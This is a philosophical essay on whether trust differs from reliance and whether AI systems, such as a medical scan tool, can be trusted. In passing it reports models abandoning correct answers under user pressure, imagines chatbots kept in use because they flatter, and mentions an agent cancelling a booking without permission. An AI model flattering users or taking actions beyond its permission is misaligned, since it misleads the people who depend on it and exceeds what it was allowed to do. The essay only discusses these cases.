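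Holton also thinks that people can decide to trust without believing that the trustee will prove reliable. He discusses a game in which someone falls backwards and relies on others to catch her. She may be far from sure that they will, but Holton still counts her letting herself fall as trust. On his view, she needs only to act on the supposition that they will catch her, and to do so from the participant stance.

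Katherine Hawley thought Holton's account left something out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts her example of a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A man in the same office gets used to eating her leftovers and stops bringing his own food. One day she is hungry and finishes everything. It would be reasonable for him to be disappointed, but suppose he feels betrayed. On Holton's account, he trusted her to feed him, because he regards her as a person whose conduct he can resent. It seems more accurate to say that he had no right to expect her to feed him.

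Holton could reply that unreasonable trust is still trust, and that this man trusted his colleague foolishly. That may be right, but then Holton's account does not explain when resentment is reasonable. That depends on what the colleague owed him.

### Interests and commitments

In the political theorist Russell Hardin's 2002 account of trust as *encapsulated interest*, a trustor expects the trustee to adopt her interests as his own because he wants to maintain their relationship. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* quotes Hawley's illustration, in which someone leaves a vase with a friend and believes the friend will look after it because keeping it safe has become one of the friend's own interests. The trustee needs neither affection for the trustor nor moral virtue. The account also covers a garage owner who charges a customer fairly for brake pads because he hopes to service her car for the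 next twenty years.

Holton's trickster also poses a problem for Hardin's definition. If he courts the widow for a few months first, he can expect her to take up his interests because she wants the relationship to continue. He would then trust her by that definition, even though he plans to disappear with her savings.

Hawley's main objection is that a person can lack trust in someone without distrusting him. Someone who leaves her vase at home hasn't relied on the stranger across the street to look after it, and she doesn't suppose that he has any interest in its safety. She neither trusts nor distrusts him, but she would distrust him if distrust were simply the opposite of what Hardin describes. Similarly, Durán and Pozzi remark that a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her physician to repair her car, because car repair has nothing to do with him.

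Hawley concluded that commitment distinguishes trust from reliance. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Their motives don't matter. She understands commitments broadly, so people can acquire them through a role or a conversation as well as a promise. Someone who answers the question "Are there any beers in the fridge?", for example, commits to telling the truth.

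This explains the lunch case, since the colleague never committed to feeding anyone. It also explains the case of Kant's neighbours better than goodwill does. Suppose Kant had disliked his neighbours but promised one of them that he would knock on her door at five every morning. If he then slept in, he would have let her down, although she never counted on his goodwill.

Hawley's definitions have awkward results of their own. Suppose two friends have each promised to feed a woman's cat, and she relies on only one of them because he lives nearer. She believes the other friend has a commitment but does not rely on him to meet it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts him. A baby also seems unable to believe that its mother has a commitment. Hawley's account therefore fails Baier's requirement that infant trust should count, unless the belief can be so minimal that it hardly differs from expecting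 to be fed.

A case in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) is harder for the commitment account. A client knows that her tax adviser is slapdash but that his boss regularly audits his work, so she can rely on him to do her taxes well. Pritchard holds that she doesn't trust him. Yet the adviser has taken on the work, she believes that he has a commitment to do it properly, and she relies on him to do so, which seems to be all that Hawley requires. Hawley's defenders could say that the client relies on the boss to make the adviser meet his commitment, rather than on the adviser to meet it. But then it matters why the adviser does good work, and Hawley had hoped to leave motives out.

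In *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, Kelsall (2022) suggested that philosophers were wrong to look for one motive that fits every case of trust. On this view, the relationship between two people determines whether trust requires a particular motive. If a man visits a friend in hospital only to improve his reputation, he has not done what she trusted him to do as a friend. But a voter who trusts a politician to serve the public may not care whether the politician does it out of patriotism or a desire to be thanked. This would explain why goodwill seems essential in Baier's examples of family life and unnecessary in many of Hawley's.

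### Trust as an expectation

The opposing tradition defines trust without an extra factor. In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta described it as a level of subjective probability: how likely one person thinks it is that another will perform a particular action. In his definition, she must make this judgement before she can monitor the action, or without being able to monitor it at all, and the action must affect what she does herself. For Gambetta, a trustworthy person is one who is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that cooperating with him is worth considering.

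By this definition, the neighbours did trust Kant to take his walk, since they thought it very likely and planned their day around it. Gambetta's supporters can accept this result. They can also explain the white flag without assuming goodwill in the enemy army. The surrendering soldiers think their enemies will probably hold fire, perhaps because the enemies hope for the same treatment one day.

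Such an account could deal with the audited adviser. Suppose he gets 98 returns in 100 right while his boss checks them but would get only 80 right if the checks stopped. A second, conscientious adviser gets 98 right whether or not anyone checks. A client who knows this is equally confident in both for this year's return, so on Gambetta's definition she trusts them equally to get it right. The definition can also explain why that may sound wrong. She is highly confident in the first adviser and his boss together, but much less confident in the adviser alone, because she expects him to get only 80 right without the checks. So the case does not establish that trust is more than confidence. It may show only that people who ask whether she trusts him want to know what she expects of him when nobody checks his work.

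One way to test this reply is to remove the boss and keep the doubtful motive. Imagine an adviser who despises his clients but cannot bear untidy accounts. He gets 98 returns in 100 right with nobody checking, though he has no more goodwill towards his clients than Kant had towards his neighbours. Many people would find it natural for his clients to say that they trust him with their taxes, which suggests that Pritchard's example is persuasive mainly because of the outside pressure, not the lack of goodwill. But this adviser has also taken on a job, so Hawley can agree that his clients trust him. The case therefore counts more against Baier and Jones than against Hawley.

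Ferrario likewise observes that in professional settings trust can rest on a rational assessment of someone's competence and reliability, with little regard for feelings or morals. People choose plumbers this way. Baier answers that plumbers and surgeons have discretion that their customers cannot supervise. A surgeon who botches an operation may be able to present the result as an unavoidable complication, so his patient trusts him to use his powers without malice and to report honestly how he used them. She may ask only about his success rate because she takes his honesty and lack of malice for granted.

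Baier is surely right that the patient expects more than competence. A brilliant surgeon who lied to her afterwards would have failed her. But Gambetta's account can cover this, because a person can also judge honesty to be more or less likely. The patient can assign one probability to the operation's success and another to the surgeon telling her the truth about it. To show that trust goes beyond expectation, philosophers need to identify something that no list of probabilities would include.

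### Can people trust without relying?

Baier, Holton and Hawley all treat trust as a special kind of reliance. In 2024 Kelsall used four cases to argue that this is a mistake.

In the simplest case, Sarah needs a cat sitter. She thinks her friends Tom and Anna are equally competent and willing, and she asks Tom because he lives on her street while Anna lives in the next town. Sarah could truthfully tell Anna, "It's not that I don't trust you," but if trust required reliance, she would trust only Tom. In a second version, Tom is her best friend and Anna is her mortal enemy, but Anna loves cats so much that she would look after Sarah's as well as Tom would. Kelsall says that Sarah trusts Anna as a cat sitter, though in little else. This version is also a problem for Baier and Hardin, because Anna has no goodwill toward Sarah and no relationship with her that she wants to preserve.

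In the third case, a regulator must apply the same rules to three organisations. Two are trustworthy but the third is not, so the regulator inspects all three closely. It doesn't depend on any of them to behave well, yet Kelsall holds that it trusts the first two because it believes they would behave well without inspections. Other philosophers, including Philip Pettit and Onora O'Neill, have regarded this kind of supervision as incompatible with trust.

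In the last case, Susan has cheated on her partner Sam, and they decide to stay together. Sam has serious doubts about her but doesn't check up on her, because he wants their relationship to recover. Philosophers call this *therapeutic trust*, and Victoria McGeer regards relying on someone despite such doubts as a particularly substantial kind of trust. Kelsall objects that this implies Sam trusts Susan most just after the affair, when he doubts her most, whereas people normally describe trust as coming back slowly. Kelsall cites interviews in which people whose partners had been unfaithful said they had stayed for their children or their faith, and saw their urge to look through their partner's phone as a sign of how little they trusted them. Sam's case also counts against defining trust as reliance without monitoring, since he relies on Susan without checking up on her but does not trust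 her.

Kelsall therefore separates trust from *trusting reliance*. Trusting reliance, which Hawley called trust, is relying on someone to keep a commitment that one believes they have. Trust is the belief that they would keep the commitment if one relied on them to do so. Sarah trusts both friends and trustingly relies on Tom. Sam trustingly relies on Susan and may come to trust her later.

Ordinary speech gives some support to the distinction between trust and reliance. Kelsall borrows two example sentences from Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton. "I trust you. You can look after the cat" makes sense, because the trust is a reason for handing over the cat. "I rely on you. You can look after the cat" sounds like a mistake. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* makes the related point that reliance, unlike trust, responds to practical reasons. If someone offered Sarah a thousand pounds to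 leave her cat with a stranger, she could accept and rely on him, but the money could not make her trust him. Hieronymi (2008) similarly argues in *The Reasons of Trust* that a person who needs such reasons to trust someone does not fully trust him.

A defender of reliance could say that Sarah merely considers Anna trustworthy, and would start to trust her when she handed over the keys. English allows both descriptions, but Kelsall's description clearly better explains why people rely on one another, because a belief Sarah holds before handing over the keys can be a reason for doing so. It also fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

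If Kelsall is right, trust need not include reliance, so "trust is reliance plus an extra factor" is a poor slogan. Philosophers still have to say what distinguishes trust from an ordinary forecast. Kelsall answers that the belief concerns a commitment. But this also covers the slapdash tax adviser, whose client believes that, because of his boss, he would keep his commitment if she relied on him. Kelsall could exclude him by treating the audit like the regulator's inspections, as something that takes the place of trusting reliance. The definition would then have to specify that he would keep his commitment even without the audit.

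### What the betrayal test can show

Kelsall argues that trusting reliance, not trust, exposes people to betrayal, so a person can rightly feel betrayed by someone she did not trust. If Susan has another affair, she betrays Sam even though he never stopped doubting her. Likewise, if the others in the falling game have agreed to catch the nervous woman and then step aside, they betray her, however sceptical she was.

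People can also trust without being ready to feel betrayed. A baby presumably cannot feel betrayed in any full sense. A mother who lends her son the car may trust him completely but be too forgiving ever to hold a crash against him. Someone who is trusted can also fail without betraying anyone. If a friend sets out in good time to collect someone from the airport and her engine dies on the motorway, she has not betrayed him, though he trusted her to be there. Baier's wording leaves room for milder cases, since she says, in effect, that failed trust can betray people or at least let them down.

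Readiness to feel betrayed is therefore better treated as a sign of trust than as a part of it. It indicates that the trustor thinks the trustee owes her something, and some cases show that he can owe her more than a good result. In one of Kelsall's cases, Sally tells Joanne a secret. Joanne passes it on to Arabella, who dies in a car accident before she can repeat it. The leak does not harm Sally, but Joanne has still betrayed her. Pritchard describes a similar case, in which a man tells a lie that happens to be true. His listener ends up with accurate information but still feels betrayed on learning of the lie.

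Pritchard also uses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a schoolteacher who says what an honest person would have said. She teaches evolution accurately and well because her job requires it, but she is secretly a creationist and believes none of it. Pritchard thinks that a pupil who had given up the creationism he was raised with because of her lessons would feel betrayed when he learned this. Some readers may disagree, since a teacher's job is arguably to teach the science and not to disclose her beliefs. If Pritchard is right, the pupil was counting on her sincerity as well as her accuracy.

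Gambetta's followers can add sincerity to the list of things the pupil thought likely, but they cannot so easily explain why its absence wrongs him when an equally unexpected snowfall would not. A *predictive* expectation is a forecast, while a *normative* expectation is a demand that someone may fail to meet, as when a head teacher expects every pupil to hand in homework but forecasts that a third of them won't. Her demand would stay the same if she forecast that all of them would fail, so adjusting the probability cannot turn the demand into a forecast. People plainly have normative expectations of their friends, doctors and tax advisers, and a list of probabilities leaves these out.

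The narrow reliability definition is incomplete for trust between people. A wife who was 99% sure that her husband would be faithful, but regarded this only as a prediction, would lack something that most people mean by trusting him. The betrayal test is a much weaker reason to deny that any other kind of trust exists. Making the possibility of betrayal part of the definition assumes from the start that a skydiver does not trust her parachute. Pritchard accepts the contrast between betrayal and disappointment but still says that the skydiver trusts her parachute, and counts trust in people and trust in objects as two varieties.

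## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

If a skydiver can trust her parachute, a doctor can presumably trust her scan tool. Many philosophers deny both. Their argument about AI systems has two premises and a conclusion, in which X stands for whatever trust requires beyond reliance:

1. A person can trust something only if it has X.
2. AI systems lack X.
3. Therefore, people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

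Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject the conclusion that AI systems can only be relied on, but they point out that it would not make these systems untrustworthy. A swindler is untrustworthy, and it makes sense to ask whether he deserves trust. If the argument is right, asking this about a scan tool makes no more sense than asking what colour the number seven is. In 2019 DeCamp and Tilburt, writing about medicine, called trust in AI a "category error". That year the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, called its idea of "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense".

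### What AI systems are said to lack

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, compares two people who each rely on someone. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave at nine on Monday, as she has done every Monday for a month. A man in chronic pain relies on the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Only the patient trusts the person he relies on. One explanation is that he expects the doctor to act from the right motive, such as goodwill. Another is that he thinks she ought to help him, not just that she will. Hatherley argues that AI systems cannot be trusted in either sense because they have no motives and cannot bear obligations. If one missed a fatal disease, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

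Hatherley worries that AI systems will become so accurate that doctors ought to defer to them, which would leave patients depending on something they cannot trust. But a patient could still trust her doctor to know when to defer, just as she trusts him to know when to rely on a blood test.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) lists five conditions for trusting someone to do something. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do it, believes the trustee is competent, is vulnerable to what the trustee does, may feel betrayed if the trustee fails, and expects the trustee to act from goodwill or a sense of commitment. AI systems can meet the first three. Some theories of trust require no more than that, but Ryan thinks they describe only reliance. In his example, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him but do not trust him.

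According to Ryan, AI systems cannot meet the other two conditions. Goodwill requires the ability to feel something about the person counting on you, and a commitment requires someone who can take the blame for breaking it. He discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's imaginary robot chauffeur, which refuses to run a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its program left it no choice.

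*Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al's summary of his own journal article, distinguishes trust from mere reliance by whether the trusted party responds to being trusted. Telling a friend "I'm counting on you" gives him an extra reason to keep a secret, which makes it safer to depend on him. Expecting a car not to break down does nothing to prevent a breakdown, and trusting YouTube does not make it recommend better videos.

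This version explains why people would want a separate word for trust, but it excludes some people who seem to deserve trust. A scrupulous accountant might do equally careful work for every client, whether or not they trusted her. Al's condition implies that she is no more trustworthy than a good calculator. He also holds that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust cannot be trustworthy, even if it delivers perfect care. But many patients would surely trust that hospital with an operation.

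The sceptics also disagree about whether people can trust dogs. Ryan says that an owner whose dog tears up the couch can be disappointed but not betrayed. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al responds to the objection that people trust animals and institutions, so they should be able to trust AI systems too. He accepts that people can trust both animals and institutions, because both can respond to trust. A blind man who trusts his guide dog at a crossing satisfies this condition, though he is unlikely to think the dog morally responsible for a mistake. If he does trust it, people can trust something they cannot properly blame, so a lack of moral responsibility is not enough to rule out trust in AI systems.

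### Whether talk of trust shifts the blame

Ryan and Al also object on practical grounds to talk of trusting AI. Ryan argues that calling a system trustworthy implies that it can be held responsible for its failures, which makes it easier for its builders to avoid responsibility. Some philosophers have argued that it is unfair to blame designers for what learning systems do, because designers have too little control over them. Ryan replies that a carmaker whose self-driving car crashes because of faulty software cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy. Al adds that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not change its next route, whereas blaming a friend may change how he behaves.

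Technology and Society's *AI vs “AI”* parodies two excuses that a maker might give. The first, which worries Ryan, is that the system learned things after the company built it and is no longer under the company's control. The second is that the driver should have been paying attention, which blames the user instead of the machine. A company can make the second excuse without mentioning trust. Calling the scan tool a mere instrument could even help its maker argue that doctors are responsible for how they use it.

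There is little evidence that the word "trust" shifts blame. The philosopher Juri Viehoff doubts it does, citing research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought they could judge AI systems as trustworthy or not were no more likely to hold the systems fully morally responsible. People who say they trust their cars still complain to the manufacturer when the brakes fail. But companies have more reason than most drivers to exploit the word's ambiguity, so a survey of ordinary users does not settle how companies will use it.

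### Trust without goodwill or obligation

Some philosophers reject the first premise, that trust requires X. C. Thi Nguyen defines trust as reliance with an *unquestioning attitude*. A climber halfway up a cliff relies on her rope without thinking about whether it will hold, and she tends to put aside any doubt that occurs to her. The rope doesn't need a mind for her to rely on it this way, so Nguyen holds that people can trust ropes, phones and even the ground. They could hardly get anything done if they constantly questioned these things. When something they have stopped questioning fails, they may feel more than disappointment, as in Viehoff's example of a violinist whose bow fails during a concert.

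Nguyen's definition fits the case of the night-shift doctor better than the definition of trust as reliance without monitoring. She still doubts the results she leaves unchecked, so by his definition she does not trust the tool.

A sceptic can reply that Nguyen has described a particular way of relying on something. By his definition, the burglar trusts the homeowner once he stops wondering whether she will leave at nine. Nguyen could accept this, but he would still have to explain what the patient expects of his doctor that the burglar does not expect of the homeowner.

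Ramón Alvarado argues that AI systems are technologies for producing knowledge, so they deserve purely *epistemic* trust, if any. On this view, a doctor would trust the scan tool as a source of information about patients' lungs, without expecting goodwill from it. Ryan could agree with Alvarado about when she should believe the tool, but call her attitude reliance rather than trust. Zanotti and colleagues object that a purely epistemic account leaves out fairness and respect for people's autonomy, which are among the reasons to want a word that covers more than reliability.

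Zanotti and colleagues give the example of AI systems that detect skin cancer. Such a system may do very well in tests but worse on dark skin if the test images included few patients with dark skin. It may also be impossible to reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis or determine who is responsible for a wrong one. Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose that trust in AI systems and trust in people are different notions with a common core. In both cases, the trustor is vulnerable, needs the trustee to be reliable, and wants some further assurance. For someone on a rickety ladder, this assurance is partly that the colleague holding it has a moral obligation not to let him fall on purpose. For someone who depends on an AI system, it comes from things like fairness, transparency and human oversight. Donati (2025) also looks for a middle position in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension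 in human-AI interactions narrative*, and opposes both dismissing trust in autonomous systems as misplaced and applying theories of "genuine" trust to them.

A sceptic can answer that poor results on dark skin are a failure of reliability, which testing on patients with dark skin would reveal. Fairness, transparency and oversight do go beyond reliability, but a hospital can demand all three without calling the combination trust. Using the same word for people and tools also obscures a difference in obligation. The colleague has a duty not to drop the man on the ladder, but even when a scan tool is fair and transparent, only its makers have duties to its patients.

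Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust it would be best to have. He asks how well a narrow concept, which covers only people and similar agents, and a wide concept, which includes machines, can do four things:

- distinguish trust from reliance;
- explain how people cooperate;
- make sense of their feelings when trust fails;
- account for distrust.

Viehoff finds neither the wide nor the narrow concept of trust clearly better, as long as everyone uses the same one and knows which it is. Confusion arises when people apply the wide concept to a machine but keep associations that fit only the narrow one, such as an expectation of goodwill. Sceptics want to prevent this by teaching people not to speak of trusting machines, but Viehoff points out that teaching people to stop expecting goodwill from machines would also prevent it.

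Viehoff's main argument for the wide concept concerns distrust. If people cannot trust a scan tool, they cannot distrust it either, and can only decline to rely on it. He thinks they need a stronger response to technology that is hard to understand and that large companies more or less force on them. Otherwise, a company could dismiss a patient's complaint that she distrusts its tool as a misuse of words. Public distrust might also push designers to do better.

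Sceptics can say that this patient should direct her distrust at the company, which, unlike the tool, can respond to it. If she has nothing against the company and merely expects the tool to make mistakes, she can say so. The narrow concept therefore seems to let her express her concern in either case, though "we distrust this machine" might be more effective in a public campaign than a statement about error rates.

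*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) gives another reason to take distrust seriously. It finds that technical fields use something close to the narrow reliability definition and expect people to trust a system that has passed a technical evaluation. But trustworthiness involves more than reliability, so distrust can be reasonable even after a good test result. A benefits claimant may accept that a fraud detector is accurate and still have good reason to distrust it if officials use it to search only her neighbourhood. It makes little practical difference whether she says she distrusts the detector or the officials.

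### Minimal intentions and functional obligations

Other philosophers accept that trust requires some kind of intention but think that AI systems have it, at least in a modest form. Georg Starke and colleagues argue that trustworthiness requires intention of some kind. According to Zanotti and colleagues, Starke's group weakens the concept enough for artificial systems to qualify.

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is one way to make sense of such a weak concept. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as having beliefs and intentions because that helps to predict its behaviour. A chess player may find it useful to suppose that her computer opponent wants to protect its queen. The stance adds little for the scan tool, since supposing that it wants to find tumours doesn't help anyone predict more than its test results already allow. A sceptic can also object that intentions don't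 imply goodwill, since the chess computer "wants" to beat the player and the burglar intends to steal from the homeowner.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness without appealing to psychology, as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They think an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Its designers intend some of these functions, but it can also acquire functions from its history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because doing so benefited earlier animals and helps explain why hearts still exist. If the two kinds of function conflict, the one acquired from history takes priority. On their account, a diagnostic tool designed to crash whenever it encounters a common kind of tumour works as designed but is not trustworthy, since tools of its kind still exist partly because they find tumours.

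*Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, a short published reply, agrees with much of this proposal but raises a concern about its reliance on obligations that come from functions. A sceptic will share that concern, because a heart that stops has malfunctioned without wronging anyone. If a scan tool's obligations are of the same kind, they do not make it something that can owe a patient help and deserve blame for not providing it, which is what Hatherley said was missing.

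A system's history may also give it an unwelcome function. Suppose chatbots that flatter people stay in use because their users keep coming back. Flattery would then help explain why these chatbots exist, and if it counts as a benefit, an especially flattering chatbot would be especially trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could answer that flattery does not really benefit users, but they would then have to say which benefits count and for whom. The same question applies to slot machines, which benefit casinos but not most gamblers.

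### Whether language models and agents make a difference

Ryan limits his argument to *narrow AI*, systems built for specific tasks, and sets aside more general systems as speculative. Al's examples are mostly systems that recommend videos or plan routes. The language models and agents of 2025 and 2026 take on a far wider range of tasks, and users can tell them in ordinary words what is at stake, so the second premise may no longer be true of them.

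Al's version is the easiest to challenge. If a nurse tells a chatbot that she is counting on it to get a dose right, her words become part of its input and can change its answer, whereas telling a car the same thing has no effect. But the change may not improve the answer. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, a model instructed to agree with its users usually gave up correct answers when a simulated user kept pressing. A sycophantic model that is told someone is counting on it may just become more agreeable, instead of more careful as a trustworthy friend would.

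Researchers could test whether a model makes fewer mistakes when users say they depend on it. If it does, Al could still say the nurse's trust didn't move the model. Perhaps its training data contained more careful answers after such pleas, and it reproduces that pattern. Al would then need to explain why this doesn't count as being moved by trust, while a dog's training does.

Attributing intentions to an AI system is also more useful when the system is an agent. Someone who watches an agent compare trains, check a bank balance and cancel a hotel will predict its next step better if he supposes that it is trying to get him to Leeds. *The Embodied Hijack* accepts that treating a system as an agent can be rational when this reliably predicts what it does, but warns that such predictions become fragile if the underlying system is unstable. For example, Naveed and Fain found that new standing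 instructions were enough to make a model that had resisted pressure give in. A user who had come to see the model as a candid adviser could be wrong about it after a change to instructions she never saw.

Other versions of the premise are less affected. Ryan requires the trustee to feel something about the trustor, and a chatbot can write that it cares without feeling anything, so better conversation does not meet his requirement. An agent that cancels a hotel booking without permission has no money of its own to refund, and nobody would think its apology enough. It has become harder to deny that AI systems respond to what users tell them or behave as if they had intentions, but this does not show that they have goodwill or can bear responsibility.

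### Trust in the people behind the system

Other writers agree that machines lack X and look for it in the people who make and use them. Margit Sutrop connects trust in AI with its designers, and Al recommends trusting developers and the institutions that use their systems. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on the diagnosis of rare diseases, quotes a suggestion by Starke and colleagues that people may trust a medical AI system indirectly, because they trust those who develop and regulate it. The study's interviewees said that one also needs to trust the tools' performance, which the developers' good intentions do not guarantee.

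Philip Nickel holds that an AI system can be trusted while people remain responsible for it. On his account, someone trusts an AI system if she gives it discretion over something she values, expects it to perform its role and thinks that it ought to. A doctor who signs off scans that the tool has marked as clear, without opening them, has given it discretion over which patients need a second look. If it fails, she can say that it didn't do what it should have, but she blames its designers. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that a panel of experts agreed on a similar definition, in which trust means giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific healthcare task. The experts added that the person who gives it this power takes a risk and becomes vulnerable to betrayal.

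A sceptic can object that trust and blame should have the same target. If the designers are the ones who can betray the doctor, she trusts them and merely relies on what they made. Nickel can reasonably answer that the doctor may never have heard of the designers and still have a definite view of what the tool ought to do. But people also say a kettle ought to boil water, so her view of what the tool ought to do may be little more than knowing what it is for.

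Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani extend trust to networks of people and machines. They use the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of *default trust*, the habitual expectation that people in a certain place will behave properly. Someone who buys from eBay counts on sellers, support staff, programmers and software without knowing most of them. An airline passenger may resent the airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that the airline example works against them, because a passenger can trust the airline as a whole without trusting each part of it, whether a steward or a booking program.

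Others question whether people can be separated so neatly from their tools. Hatherley claims that only beings with agency can be trusted. Lancaster University's *Configuring ethical AI in healthcare* responds that patients trust the person wearing the stethoscope, not just anyone they find in a doctor's office. Equipment affects whom people trust, but this doesn't make it a trustee, since a patient who found only a stethoscope would still wait for the doctor.

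### After a missed cancer

Suppose the scan tool marks a man's scan as clear and the doctor signs it off without opening the image. Eight months later, another hospital finds a tumour that is plainly visible in the original scan. None of these philosophers discusses this case, but the table shows what their accounts seem to imply about it.

| Account | What failed or was violated | Who or what fell short |
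|---|---|---|
| Hatherley, Ryan and Al | The doctor's reliance on the tool, and perhaps the patient's trust in people | The makers, doctor or hospital, if they neglected a duty |
| Nguyen | The doctor's unquestioning reliance, if she had stopped doubting the tool | The tool, but it wronged nobody |
| Alvarado | The doctor's trust in the tool as a source of knowledge | The tool, but it wronged nobody |
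| Zanotti and colleagues | Reliability, and perhaps fairness or human oversight | The tool, and whoever made the relevant choices about its design and use |
| Starke and colleagues | Trust in the tool, or indirectly in its makers and regulators | The tool in a weak sense, and perhaps those people |
| Simion and Kelp | The tool's functional obligation to find tumours | The tool, though one miss need not make it untrustworthy |
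| Nickel | The expectation that the tool would use its discretion as it should | The tool, with any blame going to its designers |
| Buechner and Tavani | The patient's default trust in the hospital's service | The network as a whole |

The patient may not have known that the tool existed. If he did not, he trusted the doctor or the hospital, and only the doctor trusted or relied on the tool. The doctor's attitude to the tool therefore cannot settle whether anyone wronged him.

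Answering that requires more facts. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* notes that an AI system's failure can come from incorrect training data, from applying what it learned where it doesn't fit, or from misinterpretation of its output. If the maker knew that the tool missed tumours near the collarbone and kept quiet, the maker wronged both the doctor and the patient. If the hospital bought a new scanner without testing the tool on it, the hospital is mainly at fault. If the miss was one of the errors that everyone expected from a tool that is right in 95 of 100 cases, perhaps nobody broke a promise, unless the hospital had told patients that a doctor looks at every scan. Letting doctors sign off unopened scans at that error rate might still have been wrong. None of these judgements depends on whether the doctor trusted the tool.

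### What is verbal and what is not

Much of the dispute is over the word "trust". The hospital's policy could say that doctors may "trust" the tool's clear results if it passes a monthly test, or that they may "rely on" them under the same condition, and the doctors would open the same scans either way. Hatherley and Alvarado could also agree that a doctor has well-founded confidence in the tool's results, which counts as trust under the narrow reliability definition, but they would disagree about whether "trust" is the correct name for it.

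The word "trust" matters more if it leads people to expect something that isn't there. A patient who hears that a chatbot is trustworthy may tell it things that she would tell only someone who cared about her. Ryan objects to the term partly because it encourages people to see machines as human. Designers can address that concern whichever definition they prefer, for example by not having a chatbot say that it cares. If Nguyen is right that people stop questioning what they trust, designers can also build in reminders at the points where the tool is most likely to fail.

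None of these accounts excuses the makers of an AI system on the grounds that the system itself was at fault. Even Nickel, who thinks that people can trust machines, holds humans responsible for the machines' failures. The network account carries a different risk, because when eleven organisations share responsibility, each may refer a patient to another. A hospital can reduce this risk by naming in its contracts who must investigate a missed cancer and who must pay.

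The choice of terms matters more for regulators. Ryan wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and demand trustworthiness from organisations instead. If a regulator changed the term without making that demand, companies would have to prove that their tools work but might no longer have to show that they protect privacy or treat patients fairly. Zanotti and colleagues want to keep "trustworthy AI" because it covers such requirements. Either approach could lead to the same rules, but product and company certificates cover different things. The scan tool might pass its inspection in March and receive an update in June that sends every image to an insurer. The product certificate would then describe an outdated version, but a regulator that also supervised the company could ask why it had released the update.
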